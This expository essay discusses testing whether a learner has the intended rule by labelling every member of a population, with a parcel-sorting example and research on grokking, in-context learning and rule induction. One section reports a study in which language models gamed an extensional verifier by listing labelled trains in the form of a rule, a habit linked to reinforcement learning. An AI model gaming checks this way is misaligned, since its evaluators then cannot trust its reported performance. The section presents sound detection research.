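| Who chooses them | Chance, from whatever the collectors gathered | The makers of the benchmark | Nobody, once the evaluator has defined the population |
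| What remains uncertain | Kinds of input missing from the data, and rare mistakes | Everything outside the list, and whether the model trained on the answers | How the model arrives at its labels, and whether they would change with another prompt or run |
| Ways of passing that it closes | Storing the training items | Letting developers pick their own test items | Every shortcut, declining hard items, and copying the feedback items |

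Exhaustive classification catches every shortcut because a shortcut, by definition, gives the wrong label somewhere in the population.

The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list, so the manager should define the population by attributes rather than by what the warehouse has already handled. The list will then include combinations that nobody has seen yet, but she still has to think of every attribute that matters, such as refrigeration.

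### Networks that fill in arithmetic tables

Modular arithmetic tasks can have few enough inputs to classify them all. Adding two numbers modulo 97 means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 97, much as hours wrap around on a 12-hour clock. If both numbers are integers from 0 to 96, there are 97² = 9,409 possible ordered pairs.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on a random part of such tables and tested them on all the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had to learn how the numbers were related from the equations alone. A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all its training items right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all the items in the other half right. The researchers called this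 late improvement *grokking*.

They had left out weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's adjustable values small, to emphasise how long the delay could be. In other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as those trained with most other techniques.

A network that had only stored its training items would have guessed about 1% of the unrevealed items correctly. For addition, it could do better by ignoring the order of the two numbers, because a stored 3 + 5 also gives the answer to 5 + 3. With half the table revealed, this trick would answer about half of the unrevealed sums, so answering all of them requires a more general method.

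The networks didn't always find the rule. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, they failed to generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues say these networks had effectively memorised their training items without finding any real patterns. Such a network still gets at least 95% of the whole table right, and the problem shows only in its score on the 470 or so items left out of training.

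Later studies use the same design. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the effect for addition modulo 97 after training networks on half the table. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums and tests them on the other 7,527, because networks trained on a larger share generalise without the long delay. These experiments show how to score a complete table, but even 1,882 labels are far more than "a few", so they don't show what a model can do with 20.

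Researchers also don't always require every answer to be right. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and held out 40% of the 961 sums. They counted a network as having grokked if its accuracy on the held-out sums passed 95% at least 500 rounds of training after it had learned all its training items, so a network could qualify with up to 19 mistakes. Their standard networks averaged 99.8%, and a variant that spread the work over more of the network averaged 97.6%, or about nine mistakes. For both versions, a formula fitted to the network's outputs got every held-out sum right, so the nine mistakes look more like imprecision in carrying out a correct rule than like a different rule.

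#### Two methods for the same sums

According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), Nanda and colleagues gave an early explanation of grokking in 2023 by working out how a trained transformer does modular addition. The transformer places each number at an angle on a circle, like the hand of a clock, then adds the two angles and reads off the result.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used the clock method. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and determined which "pizza slice" it fell in. This second method works badly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

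Zhong and colleagues exposed the weakness by restricting a pizza network to one of the several circles it used. The network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for some differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because one circle could compensate where another was weak. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

The pizza network's mistakes follow a pattern, as the parcel shortcut's do, but they come from an imprecise way of adding rather than from a missing condition. A pattern in the mistakes shows that they have a common cause, but the evaluator still has to work out what that cause is.

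If a clock network and a pizza network both get every sum right, their completed tables are identical, so testing more sums cannot distinguish them. It is also debatable how different their methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. On that view, the methods differ only in the details.

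#### Exact and approximate answers on full truth tables

A *truth table* lists a rule's output for every combination of yes/no inputs. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained tiny recurrent networks on complete truth tables, without holding out any rows. Units in a recurrent network can feed their output back to one another. Four units can be wired in 4,096 ways, and four yes/no inputs allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different truth tables, each with 16 rows. Talpir and Schneidman trained every wiring on every table from ten random starting points.

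For each combination of wiring and table, they recorded whether the network got all 16 rows right in at least one of the ten attempts, and the highest accuracy it reached. Most networks computed only a few rules exactly, but most reached high accuracy on the majority of rules. Networks with short loops, in which two or three units feed one another, tended to do better.

High accuracy is easier to reach on a small table than it may seem. A network that gets one of 16 rows wrong still scores 93.8%. A network that always gives its table's more common output scores about 60% on average across all possible tables.

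Because the networks trained on every row, this experiment tests which rules a network can represent, not whether it can infer a rule from a few labels. Some failures may also come from training problems that ten attempts didn't overcome. But the study shows why an evaluator should report exactness separately from accuracy. The two often did not coincide in these networks, so a score near 100% was not good evidence that a network had the whole rule.

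### Language models and complete populations

No standard benchmark appears to show a language model a few labels and then require it to label every other member of a defined population. The check in the Eleusis card game comes close, but it runs code written from the model's guessed rule instead of asking the model to label all 52 cards.

The closest experiment is by Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave language models between 8 and 256 points on a plane, each with one of two labels, and asked for the labels of other points. In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes. They ran a conventional test on 100 held-out points, but also had each model label a 50-by-50 grid of points and mapped its 2,500 answers.

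With more examples, accuracy on the held-out points generally rose, and for some models it improved much as it did for standard classifiers. But the maps remained fragmented, with patches of one label inside the region of the other, a problem the test scores did not show. GPT-4o's map was fragmented even though a straight line could separate the two labels. The held-out points came from the same source as the examples, while the grid also covered the spaces between those points.

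The grid covered only some of the plane's infinitely many points, and the researchers used it to draw the models' boundaries rather than to count mistakes, so this was not quite exhaustive classification. The models are also more than two years old. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 similar classification tasks made its boundaries smoother, so the fragmentation isn't inevitable.

Other researchers have tested language models on Boolean rules, which have yes/no inputs and outputs like the parcel rule, but they used only a sample of problems. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) does this for several families of rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple rule and a complex one, then asked about inputs on which the two rules disagree. GPT-4's answers followed the simple rule. This method needs far fewer queries than a complete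 table, but it can only distinguish between rules the researchers have already thought of.

### Costs and complications

Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of possible inputs. At one label per second, labeling them all takes 17 minutes for ten attributes, 12 days for 20 and 34 years for 30. Running a model on every possible input is the most direct way to prove how well it performs, but *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) finds this untenable for larger models and larger sets of inputs.

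Some populations are infinite, such as the sentences that a grammar allows. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests networks on every string up to a certain length, because a random sample could miss rare strings. The results don't cover longer strings.

#### A correct label for every item

The evaluator also needs a correct label for every input. A short program can label every parcel correctly, so the manager of this warehouse doesn't need a model. The test is still useful for studying how a model learns, because an evaluator can invent a rule, reveal a few labels and see what the model infers from them. But the same model might not learn an unwritten rule as well, such as how an experienced inspector recognises a suspicious parcel.

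The manager's program can also be wrong. If it left out the exemption, it would mark a perfect sorter wrong on 16 kinds of parcel, all foreign with five certificates. These apparent mistakes would look as if the model had used a shortcut, so she should check the label of at least one item in any group of mistakes before blaming the model.

It is risky to have a language model write out the list of correct answers instead. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly err by leaving correct items out, and that other models rarely notice. Reviewing models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer who checks a list item by item won't come across the items left out.

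#### Different runs and different prompts

A language model may label the same parcel differently from one run to the next. The evaluator can reduce this variation by making the model always choose its most probable answer. Or she can run the whole test several times, say five, then score the most frequent label for each parcel and list the parcels whose labels changed.

The classifications can also depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's map changed when they shuffled the same 32 examples, and that swapping the class names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped its predictions. Storing the model's internal numbers less precisely, with 4 bits instead of 8, also changed some labels where the model was uncertain.

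If the prompt counts as part of the input, twenty feedback items can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and each order would need its own table of 1,024 parcels. Treating the prompt as part of the model's settings is more practical. A perfect score then means that the model follows the intended rule with this prompt. The manager can repeat the test with a few other orders and wordings, but these are only a sample of the possible prompts.

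#### Clues from the complete list

When the list is complete, the choice of parcels can't reveal the rule, but a model that sees the whole list at once may find other clues. When the parcels are in numerical order, the exempt foreign kinds come last, as one block. The attributes are also a clue, because a person would expect a table with five certificate columns to involve a rule about certificates. And if the manager picks the feedback items herself and includes eight exempt parcels among 20, she reveals the exemption.

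She can shuffle the list, replace the attribute names with letters and choose the feedback items at random. She can also show each parcel in a separate conversation, always with the same feedback items. This stops the model from comparing parcels or letting an early mistake influence later answers, but it takes 1,004 conversations instead of one.

#### Slips in applying a known rule

A model can be given the right rule and still make mistakes. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues put complete grammars into the prompt and asked models whether the grammar could produce a particular string of symbols. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. On larger grammars, with up to 500 rules, the accuracy of all eight models fell nearly to chance. The researchers read the models' written reasoning, which suggests that many of them stopped applying the rules and guessed. They ran the tests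 in spring 2025, so current models may do better.

Requiring a perfect score on the complete population would reject many models that have learned the rule, because of occasional slips. A sorter that follows the intended rule but slips once in 1,000 parcels has only a 36% chance of labelling all 1,024 correctly. If it slips once in 64, it makes 16 mistakes on average, as many as the shortcut does.

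Comparing the lists of mistakes from two runs usually shows whether a sorter is using the shortcut or slipping at random. The shortcut gets the same 16 kinds wrong each time, whereas two runs of a sorter that slips at random once in 64 parcels share an average of only 0.25 mistakes. However, slips aren't always random. They can cluster on difficult items and recur across runs, and Petty and colleagues' models had the most trouble with large grammars. The manager can check for this by stating the whole rule in the prompt and running the test again. Any mistakes that remain can't be due to the sorter not having been told the rule.

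### Labelling each item or listing a class

The wording of the request affects the result. Language models often do worse when the manager asks which parcels to inspect than when she asks for a label for each parcel, even though the two requests seem equivalent.

*Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) compares several forms of the same task, using seven models and six existing sets of texts. In *batch classification*, a model labels each of several numbered texts. In *selection*, it lists the numbers of the texts that belong to a given class.

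| Form of the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One text at a time | 75.5% |
| Batch classification | 72.3% |
| Selection, all classes in one answer | 12.1 points below batch |
| Selection, one class at a time | 32.0 points below batch |

When the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, so that the models only had to pick out the matching numbers, the strongest models were right almost every time. The models struggled when they had to classify the texts and select the numbers together. Asking them to classify the texts first, with one worked example, raised selection accuracy by only one to three points.

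Those models were no newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in later models, in a test where every correct answer was certain. They gave models 15 words and a simple criterion, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the qualifying words. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which is 1 when a model identifies exactly the qualifying words, and falls with omissions and wrong additions. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 when judging words and 0.48 when listing them. With numbers and criteria such as "divisible by 3", it scored 1.00 when judging and 0.79 when listing.

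The models understood the criteria. When Chen and colleagues asked the same models for a small program that expressed the criterion, they scored about 0.99. Letting a model reason before answering can also remove the difficulty. For GPT-5.1, this cut the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, so a reasoning model might list parcels as well as it labels them.

Asking for a label for every parcel is still useful because it makes omissions visible. In a list of only the parcels to inspect, one that the sorter skipped looks the same as one that it cleared. A skipped foreign parcel without certificates then counts as a missed inspection, although the sorter may have been able to label it correctly. If the sorter skips an exempt foreign parcel, it gets credit for an exemption it may not have learned.

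Batching is a reasonable way to save time, since Wang and colleagues found a loss of only about three points. But their largest batches had 100 texts, so the result doesn't show that a model could label 1,004 parcels in one answer without losing track of which parcel it is labeling.

### Ned Block's machine that stores every answer

Exhaustive classification is an extensional check, so a lookup list with 1,024 correct entries would pass it. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, in 1981, to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He was responding to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. His argument runs:

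1. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite.
2. In principle, then, a team of programmers could write out every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A machine stores them all. When the judge types a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and sends the next line. After each new message, it looks for one that matches everything typed so far.
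4. Its replies are sensible for the whole hour, so it passes the test.
5. All it does is look up lines, and any intelligence in them is the programmers'.
6. Sensible behaviour is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces the behaviour.

Block accepted the obvious objection that nobody could build a machine with so many stored conversations, but thought it irrelevant because his claim was about what intelligence is. If such a machine is possible even in principle, then something can behave sensibly without being intelligent. The objection doesn't apply to the warehouse, since a list of 1,024 labels fits on a few sheets of paper.

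A better reply is that Block's programmers wrote all the answers in advance, whereas a sorter that receives feedback on 20 parcels can copy only 20 labels, which leaves 1,004 entries blank. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point with modular addition, where a table that stores the answers to three sums gives no coherent answer to a fourth.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁴ ways to fill the blanks, and only one is completely correct. In *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, Franco (2001) trained small networks on half the rows of a truth table with four inputs, repeating this for all 65,536 possible tables. On average, the networks got 50% of the unseen rows right, the same as guessing. No other method could have done better on that average, because nothing connects the unseen labels with the revealed ones when every table is included. Of the tables that fit the revealed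 rows, half have a 1 in any given unseen row and half have a 0.

The networks did much better on simple rules. Franco measured a rule's complexity by taking all pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and finding the share with different labels. When that share was between 10% and 20%, the networks labeled 88% of unseen rows correctly. The parcel rule is simple by this measure, since 576 of its 5,120 pairs, or about 11%, have different labels. The shortcut is slightly simpler, at 10%. A bias toward simple rules would help a sorter label most of the unseen rows correctly, but it would not help it learn the exemption.

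If a sorter labels all 1,004 unrevealed parcels correctly, it didn't copy those labels from the feedback. It may have worked out the rule, received clues from the test, or known the rule beforehand. The manager can make prior knowledge unlikely by inventing a rule after the model's training ends and giving the attributes meaningless names. The sorter might still write its conclusions into a list and consult it from then on, but something must have worked out the entries first, just as Block's programmers had to think of the sensible replies.

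This reply doesn't refute Block, because a machine could contain the right list if its makers knew the rule, or by extraordinary luck, and it would give the same answers. The reply only makes such a list an unlikely explanation for a perfect score in a well-designed test, and it becomes weaker as the evaluator reveals more labels. With 1,000 labels revealed, a sorter has only 24 left to predict. It could copy the label of a revealed parcel that differs in one attribute. Since 89% of such pairs have the same label, it would get about nine in ten right without having learned the rule.

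## What feedback on a few items can teach

A sorter that has seen correct labels for 20 kinds of parcel still has to decide about 1,004 others, and the 20 labels alone don't determine how to label them. In general, revealing k yes/no labels in a population of N items leaves 2^(N−k) ways to label the rest. As with the half-filled truth tables, any unrevealed item is a "yes" in half of these labellings and a "no" in the other half, so the feedback supports a prediction only if the learner can already exclude some labellings or has reason to think some more likely than others.

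### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called his version of this problem the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with emeralds. Suppose every emerald examined before time t was green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. The examined emeralds are then both green and grue, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But by the first rule, an emerald first examined after t will be green, and by the second it will be blue.

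The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because whether a word needs a time in its definition depends on which words a person starts with. Goodman shows this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a time in its definition: grue if examined before t, bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution is that people prefer words such as "green" because they have based many more past predictions on them. That preference comes from the history of a language, not from the emeralds. The warehouse has the same problem on a small scale, because the number of things a rule mentions depends on which attributes the staff record. Stated in the warehouse's ten attributes, the intended rule mentions six things, and the shortcut of inspecting every foreign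 parcel mentions one. If the staff recorded "fully certified" as a single attribute, the intended rule would mention only two.

Saul Kripke raised a related doubt about arithmetic in 1982. In his example, a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on meaning* points out that all her earlier sums also fit "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke therefore asked what shows that she meant plus all along.

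Goodman's riddle is about what a learner may conclude from labels, while Kripke's is about what an observer may conclude from somebody's past answers. Kripke's goes further, because his sceptic doubts that any fact about what the person meant settles the right answer to a new sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* identifies that supposed fact as the target of the argument. An evaluator with 1,024 kinds of parcel doesn't have to resolve this, because a decision rule, as defined here, is just the full set of answers, and she can collect the ones she is missing.

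### Version spaces

Suppose that a learner starts with a limited set H of candidate rules. Its *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every label revealed so far:

V = {h ∈ H : h(x) = f(x) for every feedback item x}

Each new label either shrinks V or leaves it unchanged. If the intended rule f is in H and only one rule remains in V, that rule is f.

The size of H puts a lower limit on the number of labels needed. A series of k yes/no labels has at most 2^k possible outcomes. If H contains more than 2^k rules, at least two of them produce the same series, and the learner can't tell which of the two is right. To be sure of identifying any rule in H, the learner therefore needs at least log₂|H| labels. Choosing each item after seeing the earlier labels doesn't lower this limit, because k labels still have at most 2^k possible outcomes.

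With no restriction on the rules, H contains all 2^1024 ways to sort the parcels, and the limit is 1,024 labels, one for each parcel in the population. If H contains only the 1,024 parity rules, the limit is ten, and ten well-chosen parcels are enough. But some sets of rules can require more labels than the limit. If H instead contains 1,024 rules that each select exactly one kind of parcel for inspection and let everything else through, the limit is again ten, yet an unlucky learner would need 1,023 labels, because each "let through" rules out only one candidate.

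### Ten labels that identify the parcel rule

Suppose the sorter starts with part of the intended rule. Domestic parcels always go through, and foreign parcels need inspection unless they have every attribute in some set S. The sorter isn't given S, which could be any subset of attributes 2 to 10, so being fragile could matter as much as having a certificate. These nine attributes have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, including the empty set, which would exempt every foreign parcel. The shortcut, which has no exemption, brings the number of candidate rules to 513.

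Nine labels can separate at most 512 rules, so they are one rule short. Ten are enough if the manager chooses the parcels like this:

1. She takes nine foreign parcels, each lacking exactly one of the nine attributes. If the parcel without attribute 4 needs inspection, attribute 4 must be in S, because the parcel has everything else. If it goes through, attribute 4 is not in S.
2. She adds a foreign parcel that has all nine attributes. Only the shortcut inspects it.

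Under the intended rule, the labels are as follows.

| Foreign parcel | Label | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks one certificate (five parcels) | inspect | That certificate is in S |
| Lacks one of the other four attributes (four parcels) | let through | That attribute is not in S |
| Lacks nothing (one parcel) | let through | There is an exemption |

Here the first nine labels are enough to rule out the shortcut, which would never let a foreign parcel through. The tenth is needed when the first nine are all "inspect", because that result fits both the shortcut and a rule that requires all nine attributes.

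A manager who already knows the rule can teach it with six labels. She shows the sorter a foreign parcel that has the five certificates and none of the other four attributes. Because it goes through, S can contain only certificates. Five more parcels, each lacking a different certificate, then show that every certificate is in S. This doesn't break the lower limit, which applies to someone who must be ready for any of the 513 rules. However, her choice of parcels depends on the answer, so a sorter could learn something from that choice. The set of ten treats all nine attributes alike and gives no such clue.

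The ten labels identify the rule only among these 513 candidates. A sorter that sorts every foreign parcel correctly but stops domestic parcels that have all five certificates also agrees with every label, because none of the ten parcels is domestic.

#### Random labels

Randomly chosen labels are much less useful. Half of the kinds are domestic, and every candidate rule lets those through, so their labels exclude nothing. The label for a foreign parcel without a certificate excludes, on average, only about 34 of the 513 rules. The most useful items are the exempt foreign parcels, but a random draw of 20 kinds includes none of them 73% of the time.

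In such a draw, an average of about 320 of the 513 rules still fit all 20 labels, and the shortcut is always one of them. If the draw includes an exempt parcel, the average falls to about 80. Even with 200 random labels, there is a 17% chance that a rule requiring both the five certificates and a fragile parcel still fits them all.

If the sorter classifies every kind of parcel and gets the 16 exempt kinds wrong, whether the errors show poor learning depends on its feedback. They don't if no label concerned an exempt parcel. After the ten chosen labels, they would be strong evidence of poor learning, because the shortcut contradicts five of those labels. Before she blames the sorter, the manager should therefore check whether its decision rule agrees with its own feedback items, and which other rules also fit them.

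### Rules and lists of exceptions

A learner can also treat corrections as individual cases to remember. The linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle, which holds that a learner who knows N different items will adopt a rule if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, and will otherwise memorise the items one by one. For 16 items, the threshold is 5.77 exceptions. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences when 5 of them broke it, but not when 6 did.

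For the 512 kinds of foreign parcel, the threshold is 82. A learner that obeyed the principle could therefore keep "inspect foreign parcels" as its rule and store the 16 exempt kinds as exceptions. It would get every parcel right without learning what the exceptions have in common.

The small language model that Friedman and colleagues trained did not follow the principle. Its accuracy fell gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant drop at the threshold. It also needed thousands of sentences to learn the kind of rule that infants learn from fewer than ten. But the infants had been listening to people for over a year, while the model started from nothing, so part of the gap comes from what the infants already knew.

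#### Airlines in a review queue

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models can use what they already know to work out a rule from corrections. Its benchmark, CLR-Bench, is for *self-evolving agents*, which keep written notes and revise them after each attempt while the underlying model stays the same.

In one task, an agent writes a program that counts flight segments on expense claims, but must leave out segments "in review queue B8". The task gives Lufthansa as one airline in that queue. The queue actually stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, which the task never says. The agent then practises:

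1. It submits a program, which usually fails the first time.
2. The feedback reveals that Thai Airways belongs to B8, like Lufthansa, and that ITA Airways does not.
3. The agent revises its notes and tries again, with up to three attempts in all.
4. It then writes a program for the test, which includes founding members that never came up in practice, such as United Airlines, along with similar airlines that don't belong.

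An agent can pass the practice by writing down "Lufthansa and Thai Airways, but not ITA Airways", but it then fails the test because United Airlines isn't on that list. The benchmark has 80 hidden rules in 20 series of four levels, and earlier rules stay in force as later ones are added. Before using a rule, the researchers checked that GPT-6-Luna, the model they then used for the main experiments, knew the group's members and did not guess the group without feedback.

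Three of the six methods for revising notes did noticeably better than an agent that kept no notes. ACE edits an itemised playbook, GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a running summary. The table also includes an agent that kept its practice programs and their feedback without revising anything. The last two columns cover only the test inputs that contain unseen members.

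| What the agent kept | Accuracy, GPT-6-Luna | With a fixed hint | Unseen-member inputs solved, GPT-6-Luna | Unseen-member inputs solved, GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | not tested | 0% | 1% |
| Raw practice history | 52.3% | 63.5% | 13% | 49% |
| ACE notes | 52.5% | 67.0% | 8% | 59% |
| GEPA instructions | 49.5% | 66.0% | 3% | 37% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52.8% | 68.3% | 8% | 60% |

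With GPT-6-Luna, these three methods gained 1.8 to 5.0 points. Their programs left out 6% to 12% of the unseen members, compared with 20% for the raw history. In 80% to 93% of cases, they left out the member that the feedback had named. One ACE playbook included the instruction "Apply membership by the exact airline value, not by name similarity." ACE passed 95% of the practice levels, so passing them showed almost nothing about whether it had found the rule.

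The other three methods did no better. Training-Free GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, and since every attempt failed, it recorded nothing. EvoSkill seldom accepted an update and scored slightly below the agent without notes. ReasoningBank stored general advice about inferring categories, and its programs then left out about half of the airlines and other items they should have counted.

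#### What the hint added

The fixed hint, which named no group, raised the accuracy of ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet by 14.5 to 16.5 points. One part explained that each label stands for a well-known named group, and the other gave a procedure for deciding which items belong. For ACE, the explanation alone raised accuracy from 52.5% to 71.5%, while the procedure alone raised it only to 55.0%.

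The parcel example would lead one to expect that result. Qiu and colleagues call the groups that fit the evidence a version space. One example, one further member and one non-member can identify a group in a library of published ones, but not if any collection of airlines is a possible answer. The explanation rules out most of those collections. Still, an agent that wrote down only two airlines had overlooked the task's statement that each label stood for a real-world category.

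The agents could apply the idea to new groups. When ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet received the explanation only at the first level, they averaged about 64% across all four levels. But Dynamic Cheatsheet didn't use the full hint reliably. When the same text had a plainer heading than "VERIFIED LESSON", Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 53.8%. The method rewrites its whole summary each time and had dropped the rule, so most of its notes no longer mentioned the label.

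The agents may have kept to lists out of caution, since two members and one non-member are little evidence and a list was enough to pass. To check this, Qiu and colleagues made a list fail twice by including in practice, from the second attempt on, another member that the first round of feedback had not revealed. ACE added the new member to its notes and left it out 93.5% of the time, but it left out the last unseen member only 9.5% of the time. The agent with the raw history left out that last member 42.0% of the time, up from 19.5%. Revising the notes seems to have discarded the evidence that lists weren't working.

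#### A stronger model

With GPT-6-Sol, a stronger model, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet solved 59% and 60% of the inputs with unseen members from feedback alone, and their overall accuracy rose to about 78%. The hint added only 3.0 and 5.5 points. Without feedback, GPT-6-Sol did no better than GPT-6-Luna on those inputs, so it wasn't just guessing the groups. More than half of GPT-6-Sol's notes named the hidden group or listed its members, compared with 6% of GPT-6-Luna's.

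The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the models. The researchers kept a group only if GPT-6-Luna, given the feedback without the hint, could identify between a sixth and two thirds of its unseen members. This removed the groups that were easy for GPT-6-Luna, but the researchers did no such screening for GPT-6-Sol. They also ran each condition only once per series. The stronger model didn't help every method. With GPT-6-Sol, ReasoningBank kept only 21% of the items that should have stayed in the count.

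### Answering with the labels themselves

CLR-Bench agents stored the corrections they received. Some models go further and repeat the given labels as their answer, even when the task explicitly asks for a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found this with SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

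A program then applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions. This check is extensional, meaning it tests only which trains the rule sends east, so a model can pass by listing every eastbound train ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east"). Models sometimes wrote the list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains any of several specific cars, one from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the list. The rule-like wording could also be a clumsy attempt to answer in the form the task requested.

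Their *isomorphic perturbation test* exposes both kinds of list. It keeps the model's answer, renames every train and car in the puzzle, and checks the answer again. Colours and other properties keep their names, so a rule about red cars still works, but a statement about "train 0" no longer applies to anything. Any answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a list.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, the two checks rank the models very differently. The last column is the total of lists and genuine rules, which is the score the extensional check alone would have given.

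| Model | Rules that survive renaming | Lists | Score on the extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 | about 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 of 250 | about 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 of 250 | about 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 250 | about 1% |

Without the renaming, the weakest of the three GPT-5 models would have come first. Across the 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 lists, GPT-5 Mini gave 83 at high effort, and GPT-5 gave 4. More than 90% of the lists in the study were for the harder half of the puzzles, so models seem to resort to listing when they can't find a rule.

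#### Whether training causes the lists

The study links the lists to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a form of training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. As far as the researchers could tell, only models trained this way gave lists, though they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models. The OLMo models allow a closer comparison because their training process is published. OLMo-3 32B gave no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same reinforcement learning, gave 13.

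To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the extensional check and the other using the check with renamed objects. The first copy's rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its extensional reward kept rising while its reward under renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

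That is good evidence that a check that accepts lists can teach a model to write them. It covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that all such training has this effect. The researchers' *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* covers many more systems, and most reasoning models on it gave few lists or none, including several from Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Every entry with more than 13 lists is an OpenAI model. OpenAI's o3 Mini gave 140, but its newer GPT-5.4 Mini gave none.

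The leaderboard also weakens the study's claim that models list more often when they have more computing time to reason. GPT-5 Mini fit that pattern, with 0 lists at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But GPT-5 Nano rose from 70 to 368 and then fell to 325, and GPT-OSS 120B rose from 4 to 57 and then fell to 11.

#### What renaming misses

The renaming test catches answers that refer to individual objects by name. A sorter that stored the tracking numbers of past parcels would fail it. The shortcut "inspect every foreign parcel" would pass, since it doesn't depend on what the parcels are called. A lookup list of all 1,024 combinations of attributes would also pass.

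Renaming can therefore show that an answer has no content beyond the labels, but it can't show that a rule is the intended one. In the train puzzles, a wrong rule that fits all the given trains still fits them after renaming, just as the right rule does.

### Choosing the examples

In these experiments, someone else chose the labelled items. A learner that chooses its own can request labels for the cases that would distinguish between its remaining candidate rules. For the parcels, it could request the ten labels that identify the rule instead of getting them by chance.

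*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compared how well GPT-4o worked out hidden systems from random examples alone and from ten random examples followed by up to 50 queries of its own. The systems were short programs that act on lists of numbers, artificial languages such as "some As followed by the same number of Bs", and an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods a person prefers.

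With only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, although the researchers gave it up to 100. A statistical program that updated the probability of each candidate rule kept improving. The program had a large advantage because its designers had given it a set of candidates that included the correct rule, while GPT-4o had to come up with its own.

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were failures to use the examples it had. One hidden program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o concluded that the program sorted the list first. One of its examples ruled this out, because the list 61, 45, 74, 27, 64 had the output 74, and the third number after sorting is 61. More examples of the same kind would not necessarily have helped, since GPT-4o had already overlooked this one.

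When GPT-4o made its own queries, it improved steadily on all three kinds of system. To test whether the queries had simply produced better data, Geng and colleagues showed GPT-4o the same data as ready-made examples, and it did worse than when it had made the queries itself. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's data but benefited from making its own queries. Experiments on people have similarly found that choosing examples helps the person who chooses more than it helps someone who only sees the results.

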